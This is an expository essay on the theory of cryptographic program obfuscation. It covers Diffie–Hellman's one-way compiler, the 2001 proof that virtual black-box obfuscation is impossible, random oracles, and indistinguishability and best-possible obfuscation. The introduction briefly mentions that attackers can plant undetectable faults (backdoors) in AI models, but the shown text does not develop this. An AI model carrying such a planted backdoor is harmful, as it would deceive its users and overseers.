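# Weakening cryptographic definitions after impossibility results: virtual black-box obfuscation, its successors, and AI backdoors

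## Before 2001: what cryptographers wanted from hidden programs

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program so that it computes exactly what it did before but its code is hard to understand. Software makers have long used informal versions of it to try to stop people from copying or taking apart their products. Attackers have broken many of these, including the scrambling system on commercial DVDs (Barak, 2016, *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*). Cryptographers want a much stronger form, in which recovering the program's inner workings is infeasible, like reading a well-encrypted message without the key.

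Cryptographers define an obfuscator as an efficient randomised compiler that outputs a program with the same function as its input, but harder to understand. Most of the theory concerns what "harder to understand" should mean. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no general obfuscator can turn every program into a "virtual black box", from which an efficient adversary learns only what it could learn by running the program. Cryptographers then tried weaker definitions, and one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, turned out to be useful and, under well-studied assumptions, achievable. Since 2022 a similar problem has come up with AI models, where an attacker can in some settings plant a fault that no efficient test will find.

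### Efficient algorithms and hard problems

Theorists usually model the program as a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that maps a fixed-length string of input bits to a fixed-length string of output bits. Any program that runs for a bounded time on inputs of bounded size has an equivalent circuit, so this model loses little generality.

An algorithm is efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time. It may toss coins, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The difficulty of breaking a scheme depends on the security parameter, a number n (such as the length of the key) that users can raise for more security. A scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has only a negligible probability of success, meaning that for every positive polynomial p, the probability is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible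 but n⁻¹⁰⁰ is not. Cryptographers use this threshold because an attack with a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance after polynomially many attempts.

Nearly everything else depends on one-way functions. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman defined these as functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert for almost every output. Their example was a login system that stores f(password) instead of the password, where f is a one-way function, so that a thief who steals the file still cannot log in. They also proposed a candidate function, which raises a fixed number to a secret power modulo a prime. With a prime of about 200 bits, computing it takes at most 400 multiplications, while recovering the power took about 10³⁰ operations by the best method they knew. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved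 it.

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function fₛ that looks random to anyone who lacks the key s. To test this, an efficient algorithm gets black-box access either to fₛ, with s drawn at random, or to a truly random function. Black-box access means that it can run the function on inputs it chooses and see the outputs, but not the code. The algorithm's probability of outputting "pseudorandom" must differ by only a negligible amount between the two cases.

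That guarantee no longer holds once someone has the code. Hada (2000), in *Zero-Knowledge and Code Obfuscation*, used this to explain the purpose of an obfuscator. A program for fₛ normally has s written into it, so a reader can extract s. A secure obfuscator would keep s hidden even from someone studying the program line by line. No obfuscator can hide s if the function's outputs reveal it. For example, if fₛ(x) flips each bit of x where s has a 1, querying the all-zero input returns s.

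### Two ways to define a secret

Cryptographers first worked out what "learns nothing" should mean for encryption. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, set the goal that an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the ciphertext gets no information about the message. This is stronger than requiring that an eavesdropper cannot recover the whole message, because a scheme could meet that requirement and still leak the first half.

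Simulation is one way to make this exact. A simulator is an algorithm that has less access than the adversary but reproduces what the adversary learned, which shows that the extra access gave the adversary nothing. For encryption, this leads to the definition called semantic security. It requires that whatever an efficient adversary can compute about the message from the ciphertext, an efficient simulator can compute almost as often without the ciphertext.

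The other way is by indistinguishability. A fair coin toss selects which of two equal-length messages, m₀ or m₁, to encrypt. An efficient tester sees the public key, both messages and the ciphertext, and guesses which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if, for any two such messages, every efficient tester is right with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Encryption must therefore be randomised, because if each message had only one ciphertext, the tester could encrypt m₀ and compare the result with the ciphertext it was given.

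Indistinguishability looks like the weaker promise, because it mentions only a choice between two known messages and is silent about partial information. For encryption the two are equivalent. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, compared three definitions then in circulation, two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Andrew Yao, and Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, presented the equivalence. The idea of the proof is short:

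- Suppose ciphertexts are indistinguishable. The simulator encrypts a dummy message, say all zeros, and runs the adversary on that. If the adversary did noticeably better on the real ciphertext, its success would itself tell the two ciphertexts apart, which is impossible by assumption.
- Suppose instead that some tester can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart. Draw the message at random from those two. The tester now learns from the ciphertext which one it was more than half the time, and a simulator without the ciphertext can only guess. So the scheme is not semantically secure.

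Cryptographers could therefore prove the convenient definition and keep the meaning of the other. The weaker-looking definition cost them nothing.

The dummy-message argument fails for programs. Nobody without the key can do anything useful with a ciphertext, so an encryption of zeros can stand in for an encryption of any other message. But an obfuscated program has to run, so a dummy would need to give the same outputs as the original on every input. A simulator with only black-box access generally can't write such a program.

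### The one-way compiler

Cryptographers have wanted an obfuscator since the beginning of public-key cryptography. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman wanted an encryption procedure E that could be published without letting anyone work out the decryption procedure D, but they had no convincing example. They illustrated the idea by multiplying the message by an n-by-n matrix of bits to encrypt it and using the inverse matrix to decrypt it. Encryption takes about n² steps and inverting the matrix takes about n³, so an attacker has to do at most n times as much work as a user. Diffie and Hellman called the example useless in practice because making the attacker's work a million times the user's would require enormous blocks.

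They then proposed an approach they considered more practical, which relied on the difficulty of understanding someone else's machine code. Unneeded variables and statements would be added to a program for the encryption algorithm E, and the result would be translated into an incomprehensible low-level program. "Essentially what is required is a one-way compiler," they wrote. They thought such compilers might be possible, since the output could be long and slow without much harm. They also required E to be complicated enough that nobody could identify it from input-output pairs, a condition that became central in later work.

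In modern terms, the proposal turns private-key encryption, where sender and receiver share one secret key, into public-key encryption. The receiver writes the encryption program with the secret key inside and publishes an obfuscated copy. Anyone can then use the copy to encrypt messages, but only the holder of the key can decrypt them.

Barak and colleagues list this among several uses for a good obfuscator. The most direct is software protection. In their example, Alice has found a faster way to factor integers. She wants to keep the method secret but sell Bob a program that uses it to break the RSA cryptosystem. A vendor could also mark each customer's copy of a program with a small change in behaviour, then obfuscate it so that the mark would be hard to remove. Barak also describes someone who, before going on holiday, gives a colleague an obfuscated program that contains their decryption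 key but decrypts only the emails about one urgent project.

A more ambitious use was homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in 1978 with outsourced computing in mind, but had no construction. An obfuscator would have made one easy to build. The key's owner could write a program that contains the secret key, decrypts two encrypted bits, applies a logical operation and encrypts the result, then publish the program in obfuscated form. Users could chain these operations into any computation. Craig Gentry built the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009 by other means.

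All of these plans involve publishing a program that contains something valuable, so they need a definition of obfuscation strong enough to guarantee, for every program, that the valuable part stays hidden.

### Random oracles and the proof of 1998

The remaining hope on the list concerned the random oracle model, which designers use to analyze protocols that rely on cryptographic hash functions. A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA, is a public function that maps inputs to short, random-looking strings. Protocols that use one are often difficult to prove secure, so designers first prove security under the assumption that all parties, including the adversary, have black-box access to the same truly random function. They then replace that function with a real hash function. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out this method explicitly in 1993 and warned that the proof does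 not guarantee the security of the real protocol. Many people still took such a proof as evidence that the design had no structural flaw.

A pseudorandom function looks random to anyone who sees only its inputs and outputs. Cryptographers hoped to obfuscate one so that its code revealed nothing more, which would let them publish the code and use it in place of a truly random function.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that no family of efficiently computable functions can replace a random oracle in every protocol. Let fₛ be any such family. Someone picks s at random and publishes it so that everyone can compute the function. A pair (x, y) is special if y = fₓ(x), meaning that the function with description x returns y on input x. Each x has only one such y, so a truly random function with k-bit outputs produces a special pair on any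 one query with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, and an efficient adversary will practically never find an input that gives one. If fₛ replaces the random function, the adversary can simply use x = s, because (s, fₛ(s)) is special.

They used this to build a digital signature scheme that breaks, by adding one step to a secure scheme. Before signing a message, the signer checks whether the message and its hash form a special pair, and if they do, it outputs its secret key. In the random oracle model this happens only with negligible probability, so the altered scheme is as secure as the original. With a real hash function, an attacker can get the key by asking for a signature on s.

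So far the scheme fails for only one family of functions, chosen in advance, so a designer could simply use another. To defeat all families at once, Canetti and colleagues let the message also include a family's number in a list of all efficient families. Checking such a message directly takes slightly more than polynomial time, because no single polynomial bounds the running time of every family on the list. They therefore had the attacker attach a short proof that the pair is special, using a proof system by Silvio Micali that allows very fast checking. The resulting single signature scheme is secure in the random oracle model, but an attacker can break it whichever real function family replaces the oracle. A similar construction works for public-key encryption, provided secure schemes exist to start from.

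Nobody would design a signer that reveals its key when given a particular input, and Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi said openly that their schemes are unnatural and imply nothing against published ones. They disagreed about what to conclude. Canetti called the random oracle method a bad abstraction for analysing security. Goldreich would allow it as a sanity check that can expose bad designs but cannot certify good ones. Halevi said he would much rather see standards built on schemes with random-oracle proofs than on schemes without them. His position seems the most useful to a practitioner, but he also identified why it is hard to defend in theory. The same alteration works on almost any scheme, so a rule for when random-oracle proofs can be trusted would have to separate each sensible scheme from its altered version.

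A function's description is itself a string, so an adversary who has it can feed it back in as an input. Black-box access doesn't allow this because it provides no description. Barak and colleagues later noted that the 1998 theorem already rules out a very strong form of virtual black-box obfuscation, though not milder ones. Under the strong form, an obfuscated pseudorandom function could safely replace the random oracle in every random-oracle protocol.

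### Hada's attempts at a definition

Satoshi Hada, then at IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo, approached obfuscation through zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such a proof is secure if a simulator can reproduce the verifier's side of the conversation without the prover. Some definitions let the simulator read a cheating verifier's code, while a stricter one lets it only run that code as a black box. Hada observed that if some protocol meets the looser definition but not the stricter one, there is a cheating verifier whose code no obfuscator can protect, because reading the code reveals something that running it does not.

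To state this he needed a definition of secure obfuscation. His first attempt required that for every adversary who reads an obfuscated program for fₛ, with s random, there is a simulator with black-box access to fₛ whose output looks the same. This was too weak, because the simulator can ignore fₛ, pick a fresh key of its own, obfuscate that program and run the adversary on it. Hada then also gave the real obfuscated program to the judge comparing the outputs, so that the output had to match the program. This was too strong, because an adversary can output the program it was given, and the simulator would have to write a working program for fₛ from queries alone. It can do that only for functions that are easy to learn, such as the bit-flipping example.

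Hada therefore settled for security against one specified adversary at a time, and defined it in both styles. In the simulation version, a simulator matches this adversary's output, and the judge comparing the two again sees the real program. In the indistinguishability version, the judge cannot tell whether the adversary worked on the program the judge is shown or on an obfuscation of another, randomly chosen member of the same family. (Indistinguishability obfuscation, defined a year later, compares programs that compute the same function.) The second version implies the first. The two styles are equivalent for encryption, but Hada did not know whether the first version implies the second for obfuscation.

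Hada's negative results were conditional. For instance, he showed that if a certain kind of zero-knowledge protocol with a constant number of messages exists for at least one problem that efficient algorithms cannot solve, then for every suitable pseudorandom function there is an adversary against which no obfuscator is secure. He could not say whether to expect such protocols. The 2001 proof assumed only that one-way functions exist, and according to Barak and colleagues it rules out obfuscators under Hada's definitions as well as under their own weaker one.

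## 2001: the proof that no general virtual black box exists

Hada's broader definition failed because an adversary can output the code it was given. Barak and colleagues avoided this by letting the adversary output only one bit, and proved that no obfuscator meets even this weaker requirement for every program.

### A definition with one bit of output

For circuits, a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator is a randomised algorithm O with three properties:

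- For every circuit P, O(P) is a circuit that computes the same function as P.
- The size of O(P) is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of P.
- For every efficient adversary A there is an efficient simulator S and a negligible function ν such that, for every circuit P, |Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ(|P|) = 1]| ≤ ν(|P|).

In the formula, |P| is the size of P, and Sᴾ means that S has black-box access to P. The adversary A reads the obfuscated code and outputs 0 or 1. The simulator S receives only the size of P and the answers to its queries, and it must output 1 with almost the same probability as A. S may depend on A, but a single S has to work for all P, so nobody can build one program's secrets into it. The size of P is the security parameter, so a user can increase security by padding the circuit with useless gates.

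The limit on size rules out the trivial solution of printing a table of every input with its output, which would reveal the function and nothing about the code. For a program with 128-bit inputs, that table would have 2¹²⁸ rows.

The definition protects only information that the program's outputs do not reveal. In one of Barak's two extreme examples, a program outputs its owner's credit card number on input 0, so every obfuscated copy will do the same. In the other, the number appears only in a comment in the code, and the obfuscated copy should not reveal it.

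The adversary's single bit can answer any yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether its secret key starts with a 1. Barak and colleagues also considered more demanding definitions, in which the adversary may output a string of any length. These fail immediately for any program that is hard to learn from queries, because the adversary can output the code it was given, which is also why Hada's definition fails. An adversary limited to one bit cannot do this.

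An impossibility proof is stronger when it rules out a weaker definition, so "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" uses the weakest definition it can. The paper notes that this definition is already too weak for most of the uses people had in mind. For example, it does not directly cover an adversary trying to forge a signature, because it considers only adversaries that output a single bit, and a signature is a long string.

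### The attack on a pair of programs

The proof is easiest to follow when the adversary receives two obfuscated programs. Pick two random strings α and β, each k bits long, and write them into these programs:

- C takes a k-bit input x. It outputs β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.
- D takes a program X as its input and runs X on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

An adversary with code for both programs runs D on the code of C and gets 1. The adversary doesn't have to understand either program, so it doesn't matter how thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled them. The obfuscated C still maps α to β, and the obfuscated D still checks for that.

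Someone with only black-box access to C and D will almost certainly see only zeros, even with 2⁴⁰ queries (about a trillion) at k = 128. A query to C returns something other than zeros only if the input is α, and any single guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A query to D returns 1 only if the submitted program maps α to β, and since β is random, any single program does so with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ too. However the queries are divided between C and D, the chance that even one gets a non-zero answer is therefore at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁷. Submitting C to D would return 1, but a black-box user doesn't have the code for C. The user also can't submit a program that forwards its input to the black box for C, because D accepts only self-contained code.

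This does not yet contradict the definition, because the adversary always outputs 1 on this pair, and a simulator could match that by ignoring its black boxes and always outputting 1. The proof therefore needs a second pair of programs on which the adversary outputs 0. This pair replaces C with Z, a program of the same size that outputs zeros on every input. D now returns 1 only if β happens to be all zeros. A simulator whose queries return only zeros cannot distinguish the two pairs.

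| | Given C and D | Given Z and D |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary with obfuscated code outputs 1 | always | with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| Simulator with 2⁴⁰ queries outputs 1 | with some probability p | with probability p, to within 2⁻⁸⁸ |

Matching the adversary in both columns would require p to be close to both 1 and 0, which is impossible. So no simulator exists for this adversary, and no obfuscator is secure for pairs of programs.

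Theorists model programs without a fixed running time as Turing machines. If X never halts, D will never halt either, so D has to stop X after a set number of steps. The attack still works because the definition for Turing machines also limits how much an obfuscator may slow a program down. D can therefore allow enough steps for any obfuscated copy of C to finish.

As in the 1998 theorem on random oracles, the attack uses a program's description as an input. Having the code gives an advantage over black-box access unless queries are enough to reconstruct the function exactly, so C has to be a function that nobody can learn from queries.

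### One program, and the trouble with circuits

Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program F with an extra input bit b. F(0, x) runs C on x, and F(1, x) runs D on x. Black-box access to F is therefore equivalent to black-box access to both C and D. An adversary with an obfuscated copy of F can fix b = 0 in one copy and b = 1 in another to get code for C and code for D. Running D on the code for C completes the attack. This proves the result for Turing machines without any unproven assumption.

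It fails for circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of only one length. Suppose D can take a program of up to 10,000 bits as input. F then has more than 10,000 input wires, so its description is longer than 10,000 bits. Fixing b = 0 gives a circuit for C that is about as large as F, which is too large for D. Giving D more input wires also makes F larger, so this circuit never fits. With two separate circuits, the designer can easily avoid the problem by bounding the size of the obfuscated C in advance and giving D enough input wires.

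The solution for a single circuit is to let the adversary pass C to D one gate at a time. The new D contains α, β and an encryption key, and it performs three tasks:

- Given a number i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns an encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and compares them with β. If they match, it returns α, and otherwise it returns zeros.

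An adversary with the code first requests encryptions of all the bits of α. It then works through its circuit for C gate by gate. For example, if the first gate computes the AND of input bits 3 and 7, the adversary sends D the encryptions of those two bits and the operation AND, and receives the encrypted output. After the last gate, the adversary holds encryptions of the bits of C(α), which is β. It sends these to D and receives α in the clear. It then runs C on α and outputs 1 if the result is not all zeros. If Z has replaced C, the result is always all zeros, so the adversary outputs 0.

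The size of C no longer matters, because each query is short. The encryption scheme in the proof encrypts a bit b as (r, fₖ(r) ⊕ b), where r is a fresh random string, fₖ is a pseudorandom function with secret key K, and ⊕ flips b if the function's output is 1. With a 128-bit r, each ciphertext has 129 bits. A request to evaluate one gate contains two ciphertexts and 4 bits that specify the operation, for a total of 262 bits. The final comparison with β takes 128 ciphertexts, or 16,512 bits. The designer can give D an input of that length, and a circuit with a million gates takes a million requests.

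Black-box access to D offers all three tasks too, but it doesn't help someone who has only black-box access to C. That person doesn't know C's gates, and the black box for C accepts only unencrypted inputs, but α is available only in encrypted form. To prove that the ciphertexts hide α, Barak and colleagues first replaced the results of all gate requests with encryptions of 0, then did the same with the encrypted bits of α. An efficient algorithm that noticed either change would break the encryption scheme. After both changes, none of D's answers depend on α, so an efficient algorithm can only guess it.

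Circuits are deterministic, but D needs a fresh random r for every ciphertext, so it computes r by applying a second pseudorandom function to its input. Both the encryption and this pseudorandom function exist if one-way functions exist, so the theorem for circuits depends on that assumption.

For efficient obfuscators, the theorem doesn't need to assume that one-way functions exist, because an efficient VBB obfuscator would itself provide one. The function is built from a circuit that outputs a secret bit b on a secret input α, and 0 on every other input. It maps (α, b, r) to the obfuscation of this circuit with coin tosses r. The function is easy to compute, and its output determines b, since the circuits for b = 0 and b = 1 compute different functions. But someone with only black-box access to the circuit can hardly do better than guess b, and by the VBB property neither can someone who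 reads the obfuscated code. Inverting the function would reveal b, so it is one-way. If efficient VBB obfuscators for all circuits existed, one-way functions would therefore exist, and the theorem would then rule out such obfuscators. This contradiction proves unconditionally that they are impossible.

### Programs that give up their source code

In an earlier abstract, Barak and colleagues described functions with one yes-or-no property that anyone can compute from any code for the function, but that black-box users can do little better than guess. The full version of the paper strengthens this from one property to the entire source code. It adds a third part to the program, which returns the full description of D and a random string γ when the input is α. An adversary with any working copy first recovers α as before, then reads off β, the description of D, and γ, and writes out the original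 program exactly. This takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the copy. A black-box user can't tell γ from an unrelated random string, even when shown both.

Barak and colleagues call such a family of programs unobfuscatable. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time fails on it, because the attack works on every circuit that computes the right function, however the obfuscator found that circuit. The obfuscator also fails even if it has to succeed on only a noticeable fraction of these programs, or has to hide only one bit, chosen in advance, from one particular adversary.

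The attack depends on reading C gate by gate. To show how much, the paper describes an imaginary world in which every program can call a shared function F. An obfuscator there can replace a circuit P with a random label. To run P on an input y, the user sends the label and y to F, which looks up P and returns P(y). Efficient VBB obfuscators for circuits exist in this world. The obfuscated program is a single call to F, so an adversary has no gates to work through. D can't make the call on encrypted inputs either, because D is part of P, and in this model a circuit of P's size is too small to make a call that long. Real code has no such F and must contain everything it needs to run.

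### How far the result extends

The table lists what the paper rules out and what each result assumes.

| VBB obfuscators ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|
| For all Turing machines, even with unlimited computing time for the obfuscator | none |
| For all circuits, if the obfuscator is efficient | none |
| For all circuits, even with unlimited computing time for the obfuscator | one-way functions exist |
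| For all circuits, even if the obfuscated program occasionally errs | one-way functions exist |
| For constant-depth threshold circuits | factoring certain products of two primes (Blum integers) is hard, or a related problem called decisional Diffie–Hellman is |
| For all secure signature schemes, private-key encryption schemes or pseudorandom functions | secure schemes of that kind exist |

For the result on errors, Barak and colleagues required that, for each input, the obfuscated program give the right output with probability at least 1 − ε over the obfuscator's coin tosses. Being right on most inputs would not be enough. Almost no strings are valid digital signatures, so a program that rejects everything agrees with a signature checker on nearly all inputs but is useless.

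The attack described above can fail against a program with errors. The requests that the adversary sends to D depend on the gates of C, so a malicious obfuscator could pick a circuit for C at random from an enormous collection, work out which requests the attack will make for that circuit, and corrupt D's answer to one of them. The attack would then always encounter the error, but an error on any fixed input would still be very unlikely, because its location depends on which circuit was picked.

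The adversary can avoid this trap by sending a fresh random encryption of the same two bits in each request. Apart from this randomness, the request depends only on the two hidden bits and the operation, which have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so the answer to any request is wrong with probability at most 64ε. To make fresh encryptions possible, the caller of D supplies a random string with each request, and a special pseudorandom function turns it into the randomness for the new ciphertext. Choosing the string at random gives the caller a properly random encryption, while choosing it maliciously gives no control over the result.

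Another hope was that VBB obfuscation might work for simple programs. Constant-depth threshold circuits are simple in the sense that a signal passes through a fixed number of layers regardless of the input's length, and each gate only checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. Naor and Reingold had already built pseudorandom functions from such circuits, with security based on the factoring assumption in the table. The demanding parts of the counterexample are its encryption and pseudorandom functions, so the whole counterexample fits into this class when it uses Naor and Reingold's construction. Any class too weak to contain the counterexample would also exclude many programs that cryptographers want to protect.

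The results on signatures and encryption address whether some definition other than VBB could still support the intended uses. The signature construction starts from any secure scheme with signing key s and adds to the key an unobfuscatable program U, whose hidden string γ is as long as s. The signature on a message m consists of the ordinary signature, the value U(m) and the string s ⊕ γ, and the verifier checks only the ordinary signature. Someone who sees any number of signatures has in effect black-box access to U, so γ looks random and s ⊕ γ hides s. Someone with any working code for the signing program can extract the source of U, compute γ and recover s. The scheme is therefore as secure as the original as long as the signer keeps the program private, but publishing the program in any form gives away the key.

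The same approach gives secure private-key encryption schemes whose keys anyone can extract from any program that encrypts. Diffie and Hellman's one-way compiler therefore can't turn every secure private-key scheme into a public-key one, whatever definition of obfuscation it meets. This isn't evidence against public-key encryption itself, which designers can build in other ways. Some private-key schemes also stay secure when their encryption program is public, since any public-key scheme can be used as a private-key one.

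The 2001 paper extends the counterexample to pseudorandom functions by replacing its zeros with pseudorandom values. It follows that obfuscated pseudorandom functions cannot replace random oracles in general. This holds even for natural protocols such as Fiat–Shamir signatures, which turn an interactive identification protocol into a signature scheme by using a hash function to generate the verifier's challenge. Some pseudorandom functions make these schemes insecure when the code for the function is public, whatever form that code takes. These functions are artificial, whereas in the 1998 theorem the protocols were artificial and failed with every function. Barak later constructed arguably natural protocols that are secure with a random oracle but fail with every efficiently computable function.

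Watermarking, in which a software vendor marks each customer's copy of a program, runs into the same difficulty. Barak and colleagues required a watermark to preserve the program's function and be hard to remove. An attacker with the marked copy should be no more likely to produce an unmarked program with the same function than someone with only black-box access. Unobfuscatable programs fail this requirement because an attacker can reconstruct the original, unmarked source from the marked copy. The definition covers only marks that leave the function exactly unchanged. Barak and colleagues thought obfuscation might help a vendor who instead changes the program's output on one random input and hides the change.

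### Is the counterexample too contrived to matter?

The proof uses a program that no vendor would sell, because it returns its secrets to anyone who feeds it an encrypted run of its own code. "On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" calls this a "somewhat contrived counterexample" and says that this is usual for impossibility results. One could accept the theorem and still expect an obfuscator to protect every program that people actually write.

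They reply, in part, that the obvious ways of excluding the counterexample don't work. Limiting computational complexity would also exclude too many useful programs. Considering only programs that serve a standard cryptographic purpose fails too, because the altered signature scheme meets the usual definition of security and the original scheme inside it can be as natural as one likes. They conclude that the virtual black-box approach to general-purpose obfuscation is "inherently flawed".

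## 2001 to 2012: weaker promises and smaller classes of programs

The 2001 theorem rules out an obfuscator that turns every program into a virtual black box. Barak and colleagues ended their paper with two ways around it, which were to weaken the guarantee and still try to handle every program, or to keep the virtual black box guarantee for fewer programs. Until 2012, nobody knew how to meet the weaker definitions for general programs, and almost all the obfuscators with security proofs worked only for very small classes of programs.

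### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The weakest definition in the 2001 paper is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An indistinguishability obfuscator O meets the same two basic requirements as a VBB obfuscator, on function and size. The third requirement no longer mentions a simulator:

- For every efficient adversary A there is a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function, |Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

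For example, one circuit might compute (x AND y) OR (x AND z) and another x AND (y OR z), with a useless gate added to make the sizes equal. The two circuits give the same output on every input. Someone who knows both circuits and receives an obfuscated copy of one should be unable to tell which circuit it came from.

The 2001 counterexample does not contradict this definition. Anyone with working code for an unobfuscatable program can recover its source, and can recover that same source from any other program that computes the same function. An adversary therefore gets the same source from both obfuscated copies and can't use it to tell them apart.

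Some secrets are safe under iO. One of Barak's examples was a program with a credit card number in a comment. A circuit can carry such a number in gates that have no effect on the output. Changing the digits changes neither the circuit's size nor its function, so an efficient adversary cannot learn them from the obfuscated copy. But the definition gives no guarantee about two login programs with different passwords, because they compute different functions.

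### Why the definition looked empty

If the obfuscator's running time is unlimited, iO exists without any unproven assumption. In the construction by Barak and colleagues, O(C) is the first circuit, in alphabetical order of descriptions, that has the same size as C and computes the same function. O therefore gives the same output for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, so even an adversary with unlimited time cannot tell which one O started from. The search is infeasible in practice because, with 128 input bits, checking a single candidate on every input takes 2¹²⁸ runs.

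This obfuscator isn't designed to hide anything, and its output could be the most readable program for the function. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) gives an example where this happens and the obfuscator is efficient. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests input bits in a fixed order, each at most once, and ends in 0 or 1. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which an efficient algorithm can find from any polynomial-size diagram for that function. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram therefore meets the iO definition perfectly. But for a password check, the smallest diagram compares the input with the password one bit at a time, so anyone can read the password from the diagram.

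In 2010, Bitansky and Canetti pointed out an even simpler case in *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation*, where an obfuscator only has to accept programs in a standard form, with one program for each function. An obfuscator that returns its input unchanged then satisfies the definition, because there are never two programs for the same function to tell apart.

A further reason for doubt came from complexity theory. P = NP would mean that whenever an efficient algorithm can check a solution to a problem, an efficient algorithm can also find one. Most researchers believe this is false, but nobody has proved it. If it were true, Goldwasser and Rothblum observed, the slow obfuscator would become fast:

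- Given two circuits, an input on which they differ is easy to check, so it would also be easy to find. An efficient algorithm could therefore decide whether two circuits compute the same function.
- Once that test is efficient, a circuit equivalent to C is easy to check too. An efficient algorithm could then find the first one by fixing its description bit by bit.

In the same world, one-way functions could not exist, because anyone can check a claimed preimage by computing the function on it. Almost all of cryptography would fail, but perfect iO would still exist. So iO alone cannot imply one-way functions, whereas an efficient VBB obfuscator does. Any cryptographic use of iO therefore needs an additional source of hardness.

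The definition still has one strong consequence for software watermarking. The earlier watermarking result used unobfuscatable programs, which left open whether ordinary programs could be marked. Barak and colleagues considered the weakest requirement they could think of, that every efficient attacker sometimes fails to remove the mark from some program. If efficient iO exists, no scheme that leaves the program's function unchanged can meet this requirement, because an attacker can remove the mark by running the obfuscator on the marked copy. That copy and an unmarked program padded to the same size compute the same function, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable. The vendor's detector almost never finds a mark in an unmarked program, so it would distinguish the two obfuscations if it still found the mark in the marked copy's obfuscation with noticeable probability.

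### Best-possible obfuscation

Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum wanted a definition that was as achievable as iO but said something about hiding. Their best-possible obfuscation compares the obfuscated program with other programs for the same function instead of with a black box. It keeps the two basic requirements and adds this one:

- For every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂).

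The learner L receives the obfuscated program O(C₁), and the simulator S receives C₂, which can be any ordinary program of the same size and function as C₁, including the one that reveals the least about how it works. S can extract from C₂ anything that L can extract from O(C₁). The obfuscated program may therefore leak a great deal, but only what every equivalent program of that size also leaks.

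For efficient obfuscators this definition is equivalent to iO. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved both directions in a few lines.

- Suppose O is best-possible. Take the learner that simply outputs the program it receives, and let S be its simulator. Then S(C₂) is indistinguishable from O(C₁). The definition also allows C₁ and C₂ to be the same circuit, so S(C₂) is indistinguishable from O(C₂) too. It follows that O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable from each other, with at most twice the error.
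- Suppose O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. For any learner L, let the simulator obfuscate C₂ itself and run L on the result, so that S(C₂) = L(O(C₂)). An efficient test that told this apart from L(O(C₁)) would also tell O(C₁) from O(C₂).

The second argument is the dummy-message argument from encryption. It works here because the simulator has a working program, C₂, to use as the dummy. The simulator also has to run the obfuscator O, so O must be efficient. The slow iO construction is trivial, but nobody knew how to build a best-possible obfuscator for all circuits, even with unlimited time.

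Because of the equivalence, an apparently empty definition implies a comparison with every other obfuscator. Barak and colleagues had already proved a version of it in which the adversary tries to tell two programs apart. Suppose Alice has a program P of 10,000 gates, and some method O′, perhaps undiscovered, would hide her secret by rewriting P as a program of a million gates. Alice doesn't need to know O′. She adds useless gates to P until it has a million, then runs an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O on the padded program.

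Alice's program, O(padded P), is indistinguishable from O(O′(P)) because both inputs to O have a million gates and compute the same function. An adversary who can extract the secret from Alice's program could therefore also extract it from O(O′(P)). But anyone who holds O′(P) can run O on it, so the same adversary would break O′, which contradicts the assumption that O′ hides the secret. If O′(P) is a virtual black box, Alice's program is one too.

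The padding is essential because without it, the guarantee covers only what programs of 10,000 gates can hide, and a larger program may hide more. Alice also has no general way to find out how much padding is enough, or whether any program for her function hides the secret at all, and if the function is unobfuscatable, no program does.

### Evidence against stronger versions

The slow iO construction is secure against adversaries with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum gave strong evidence that no efficient general obfuscator can achieve this. Their argument applies even to very simple programs called 3-CNF formulas, which check a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇". A formula is satisfiable if some setting of the variables meets every condition, and that setting is a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. Complexity theorists believe that unsatisfiable formulas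 do not, in general, have short proofs that they are unsatisfiable.

A perfect best-possible obfuscator, one whose output has exactly the same distribution as the simulator's, would provide such proofs. Let φ be the formula in question, ψ a plainly unsatisfiable formula of the same size, and S the simulator for the learner that outputs whatever it receives. The proof consists of two strings of coin tosses, r and r′, for which S outputs the same program on φ with r as on ψ with r′.

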